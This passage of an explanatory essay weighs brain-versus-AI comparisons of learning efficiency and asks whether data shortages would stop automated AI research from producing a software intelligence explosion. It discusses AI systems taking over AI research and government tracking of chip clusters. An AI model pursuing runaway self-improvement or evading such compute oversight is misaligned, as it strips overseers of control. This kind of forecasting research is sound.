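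The ranges are largely guesses that Davidson and Houlden collected by interviewing people and asking reviewers to check the results. One reader asked why fundamental improvements should stop at 30-fold instead of 300-fold or three-million-fold. According to the reply, there was very little basis for the 30-fold limit, and the true uncertainty was wider.

An expert in machine learning spends at most eight hours a day, or a third of their time, on relevant study, which gives the threefold gain at the bottom of the second row. But the years of play and school that seem irrelevant may build the prior that makes later study fast. And if the 10^24 figure has already been lowered to exclude sleep and breathing, applying the threefold gain as well would count the same hours twice.

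The brain also has physical constraints. Signals travel slowly between its regions, a synapse changes only in response to local signals, and a brain can't reuse one set of connection strengths in several places as AI models do. But chips have constraints too, especially on moving data.

Davidson and Houlden interpret the total as a gain in ability from a fixed amount of computation. Developers would run out of gains sooner if they held ability fixed and kept reducing the computation, because no software could make a pocket calculator think like an expert. Most historical measurements use this second method. According to Davidson and Houlden, Epoch AI found that the computation needed to match GPT-2 fell about a hundredfold in three years, and found no clear example of a much larger fall.

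### An undertrained brain

The largest item in the table comes from applying the Chinchilla scaling law to a person. Davidson and Houlden count each of the brain's 10^14 synapses as a parameter and assume a person receives one data point per second for 30 years, or about 10^9 in total. Under the law, a model should get about 20 data points per parameter, but the brain gets one per 100,000 synapses. By this standard the brain is severely undertrained, meaning it has too little data for its size.

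Besiroglu, who had helped correct the law's constants, calculated that better balance would reduce computation by 4.5 orders of magnitude. The same figures give about 4.7 in the 2022 formula. The table shows two ways to use that gain.

| | Parameters | Data points | Training computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The brain, on these assumptions | 10^14 | 10^9 | 6×10^23 FLOP |
| Best balance for the same loss | 2.5×10^8 | 8×10^9 | 1.3×10^19 FLOP |
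| Best balance for the same computation | 3×10^10 | 3×10^12 | 6×10^23 FLOP |

In the second row, a network with 250 million parameters learns as much as a human expert using less than a hundredth of GPT-2's training computation. That is hard to believe, which illustrates why Davidson and Houlden apply their estimate to gains in ability. In the third row, the learner uses as much computation as the brain but removes about four fifths of the loss due to limited size and data.

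The small network needs eight times as much data as a person receives, or about 250 years of experience at one data point per second. The more capable one needs 3,000 times as much, or almost 100,000 years. A human life isn't long enough for either, so a brain that has to learn within one lifetime may do best by being very large.

Knoche uses the same large size to explain why people need so little data. The brain can therefore learn from little data while wasting computation. A developer who shrank a similarly large network to save computation would lose the saving in data that Patel calculated for very large networks.

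The size of the gain also depends on what counts as a data point. The optic nerves carry about 1.2×10^7 bits per second by the earlier estimate. If four bits make one data point, as with a token, a person receives 3 million data points per second, or 3×10^15 in 30 years. That is 30 per synapse, so the brain is no longer undertrained. At 1,000 data points per second, the gain falls from 4.7 orders of magnitude to 2.3.

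Limited compute is one argument for assuming one data point per second. At the usual six operations per parameter for each data point, a learner with 10^14 parameters and 10^24 FLOP could process fewer than 2 billion data points. But this assumes that every synapse takes part in learning from every data point, which doesn't fit the brain's sparse activity. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that a brain may follow an entirely different scaling law, and their range of 10 to 100,000 reflects this.

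### One gaming GPU

Byrnes expects much larger savings in computation. He guesses that about one gaming GPU will be enough to train human-level AI from scratch and run it at human speed. A high-end card performs roughly 10^14 FLOP/s, or about 10^23 FLOP in 30 years, which is a ten-thousandth of the estimate for Astra's training. He bases his guess mainly on his views about which computations the brain carries out, and says the brain's sample efficiency is only a minor reason.

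Memory is one difficulty for this guess. Storing 10^14 synapse strengths at 4 bits each takes 50 terabytes, more than 1,000 times what a gaming GPU holds. Byrnes's program would have to do without nearly all the detail in the synapses. That may be possible, since Zheng and Meister's limit for what a person could absorb in a hundred years is less than 4 gigabytes, which would easily fit on the GPU.

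Knoche concludes nearly the opposite. Because most known ways of learning from less data require more computation, he denies that people's sample efficiency is evidence for an undiscovered algorithm that would greatly reduce both. He thinks training human-level AI will probably take more than a thousand times the computation that the best consumer GPU can provide. If so, governments could still find the most important training runs by tracking large collections of chips. He is less confident about the hardware needed to run a trained model, which might fit on one GPU.

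Knoche's survey covers known methods, so it can't rule out an unknown one that saves both data and computation. Even some known methods save both, as Lee and colleagues' grid patterns did. The brain may be another example. At Carlsmith's central estimate, a person learns from far fewer words than Astra and with a thousandth of the computation. If the brain performs 10^17 FLOP/s, an upbringing takes 10^26 FLOP, a tenth of Astra's training, and Knoche's picture of a learner that uses more computation to make up for less data looks more plausible. If the brain performs 10^14 FLOP/s or less, Byrnes's picture looks more plausible. Their disagreement therefore depends largely on how many operations the brain's work is equivalent to, which can't be determined from word counts.

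### Whether missing data would stop AI from improving itself

Even if a better algorithm exists, AI systems that took over AI research might lack the data to find or use it. In 2026 this became a dispute about the software intelligence explosion, a scenario Eth and Davidson examined in which progress accelerates while the stock of chips stays fixed.

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that automated research won't quickly produce superhuman ability in most jobs. The internet has plenty of descriptions of how to negotiate or run a company, but few records of the steps people took. He compares training on these descriptions to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He says better sample efficiency can't help when there are no relevant samples. He also doubts that simulations could fill the gap, because nobody knows what customers want until the customers choose.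 He reports that even in programming, where tests are easy to write, software maintainers would reject almost half of the fixes that automatic graders accept.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) replies that AI researchers could first improve the learning algorithm and gather data about particular jobs later. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's learning method mastered both games. AI researchers could develop a method on programming, mathematics and games, then check whether it also works for learning accounting software. Once they had a method as sample-efficient as a person, 1,000 people in each job could wear cameras and record their screens for four months, providing more than 300 years of experience per job.

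Both sides accept that a system has to learn about jobs from real data. They disagree about whether tests inside a data centre can identify the learning algorithm that will work best outside it. Forethought points out that evolution shaped the human brain for hunting on the savannah, yet people can learn string theory. This is good evidence that a learning algorithm can transfer to very different tasks, but weaker evidence that one chosen in simulation would transfer to the real world, because brains evolved in the real world. The recordings would also show other people's choices and mistakes, so a learner that needs to learn from its own choices and mistakes would still have to practise.

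Forethought accepts that poor sample efficiency would slow the explosion in its early stages. Today's models learned about current AI techniques from millions of articles and programs, but no such material would exist for a technique an AI system had just invented. A human researcher might learn it from one paper, while a model might need a large set of artificial examples. Improving the training data would also become harder once the data was better than anything human experts could write. Forethought would be surprised if these problems more than doubled the time an explosion took.

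It uses people as proof that human-level sample efficiency is possible, but acknowledges that nobody knows how much the sample efficiency of language-model training has improved. The human example can't show how long it would take to find a better algorithm.

### How much past progress came from algorithms

The history of AI gives some evidence about that search. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. If those gains came from a steady supply of inventions, more researchers could probably keep finding new ones using existing chips.

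In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce the gains by changing parts of small models one at a time and measuring how much computation each version needed to reach the same loss. Most changes reduced computation by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate reductions gave a factor of 21.7, but a model with all the changes together reduced computation by only a factor of 7.9 compared with the old design. A list of separate improvements can therefore exaggerate their combined effect, which is also a risk in Davidson and Houlden's table.

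Much of the missing progress seems to depend on scale. Before 2017, most language models were LSTMs, networks that read text one step at a time. Almost all current ones are transformers, which can process many words at once. The transformer's advantage grew as the models got bigger. Gundlach and colleagues' LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

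They extrapolated this trend to the training runs of 2023 and could account for a gain of about 3,360-fold. The move from LSTMs to early transformers contributed a factor of 352, a better balance between parameters and data contributed 3.7, and everything else they included contributed about 2.6. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, explains how the usual method of measuring algorithmic progress can mislead. If transformers are ten times further ahead of LSTMs at today's scale than they were in 2018, the method records a tenfold improvement in algorithms since then, even if nobody has changed the transformer.

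Better data may account for another large part. Byrnes compares GPT-2 with nanochat, a recent small model that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less. He attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 8 to better data, 5 to better learning algorithms and 2.5 to programs that make fuller use of the chips. GPT-2 learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while nanochat learned from carefully chosen educational text. Byrnes presents this breakdown as a plausibility check and says he has no experience training language models.

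Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that most software progress may come from better data. One example is distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one, called the teacher. DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97% of its teacher's ability and took about 3% of the training computation, but that 3% excludes the computation used to train the teacher. Distillation lets a developer copy an existing ability with little computation, but it doesn't by itself show that anyone could have reached the ability first with so little.

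Epoch AI collected estimates of the overall speed of software progress that range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold per year. Its newsletter's best guess is tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates from models released between 2023 and 2025 that the computation needed to match an earlier model fell 16-fold to 60-fold per year. This estimate includes improvements made after pretraining, which Gundlach and colleagues leave out.

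Gundlach and colleagues' result has other weaknesses. Their largest experiments used about 10^18 FLOP, and they extrapolated the trend to 10^23. Epoch AI adds that models improved over a recent year without much growth in training computation, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

If much past progress depended on growing computation, a fixed stock of chips would slow further progress. Davidson and Houlden estimate that each doubling of cumulative research effort produces 1.2 doublings of software quality. Progress accelerates if this number is above 1 and slows down if it is below. Forethought calculates that if progress would be half as fast without growth in training computation, the number would fall by half, to 0.6, and progress would slow down.

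However, large data centres would still exist, and researchers could look for new methods that, like transformers, work best at that scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* therefore treats the finding as part of a plausible case either for or against an explosion.

Byrnes estimates that the transformer's core algorithm has improved less than tenfold since 2018. He infers from this slow progress that researchers quickly get close to the best that one approach can do. If they found a different approach that needed little computation, as he expects, they could reach its limits quickly too. He therefore sees small gains within today's approach as compatible with enormous room for improvement outside it. Those small gains don't show that a better approach exists, though, and his belief that one does rests on his view of the brain.

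### Rating the comparisons

The brain can show that some level of efficiency is attainable, but it doesn't set an upper limit. Evolution keeps designs that work well enough, even if they are inefficient. In a giraffe, for example, one nerve runs down the neck and back up to end close to where it started. Developers can also use methods that no brain can, such as copying parameters from one machine to another. If an AI system matched a person's learning efficiency, we therefore couldn't infer from the comparison how much further it could improve.

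The table rates how well each kind of comparison supports the claim that better software could get more out of the same hardware. The last row, which doesn't involve a brain, is a standard for judging the others.

| What is compared | Evidence of headroom | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Power of a brain and a data centre | None | Ignores how much work each does and mixes hardware with algorithms |
| Energy used for one answer | None | A better chip and a better algorithm have the same effect on it |
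| Energy per operation and its thermodynamic limit | None | Says nothing about how many operations a task needs |
| Operations in an upbringing and in AI training | Weak | People and models end up with different abilities, and estimates for the brain span four orders of magnitude |
| Words a child hears and tokens a model reads | Weak | Priors, other senses and feedback differ, and saving data may take more computation |
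| Sensory data and training data | None | The total changes up to a hundred-million-fold with the place where one counts the bits |
| Moves needed to learn a new game | Weak | Leaves out earlier training and the reasoning between moves |
| Facts stored per connection | None | Measures compact storage, which a learner with spare connections doesn't need |
| Synapses and data points in a lifetime | Weak | Applies a law for language models to brains and depends on what counts as a data point |
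| Computation used by evolution | None | Measures how hard a prior was to find, not how much it helps |
| An ability that people learn and AI systems don't, despite similar experience and more computation | Strong | Rules out a shortage of data or computation as the cause, although nobody has yet run a fully matched test |
| Two algorithms with the same chips, data and target score | Strong | Only the algorithm differs, although the result may change at a larger scale |
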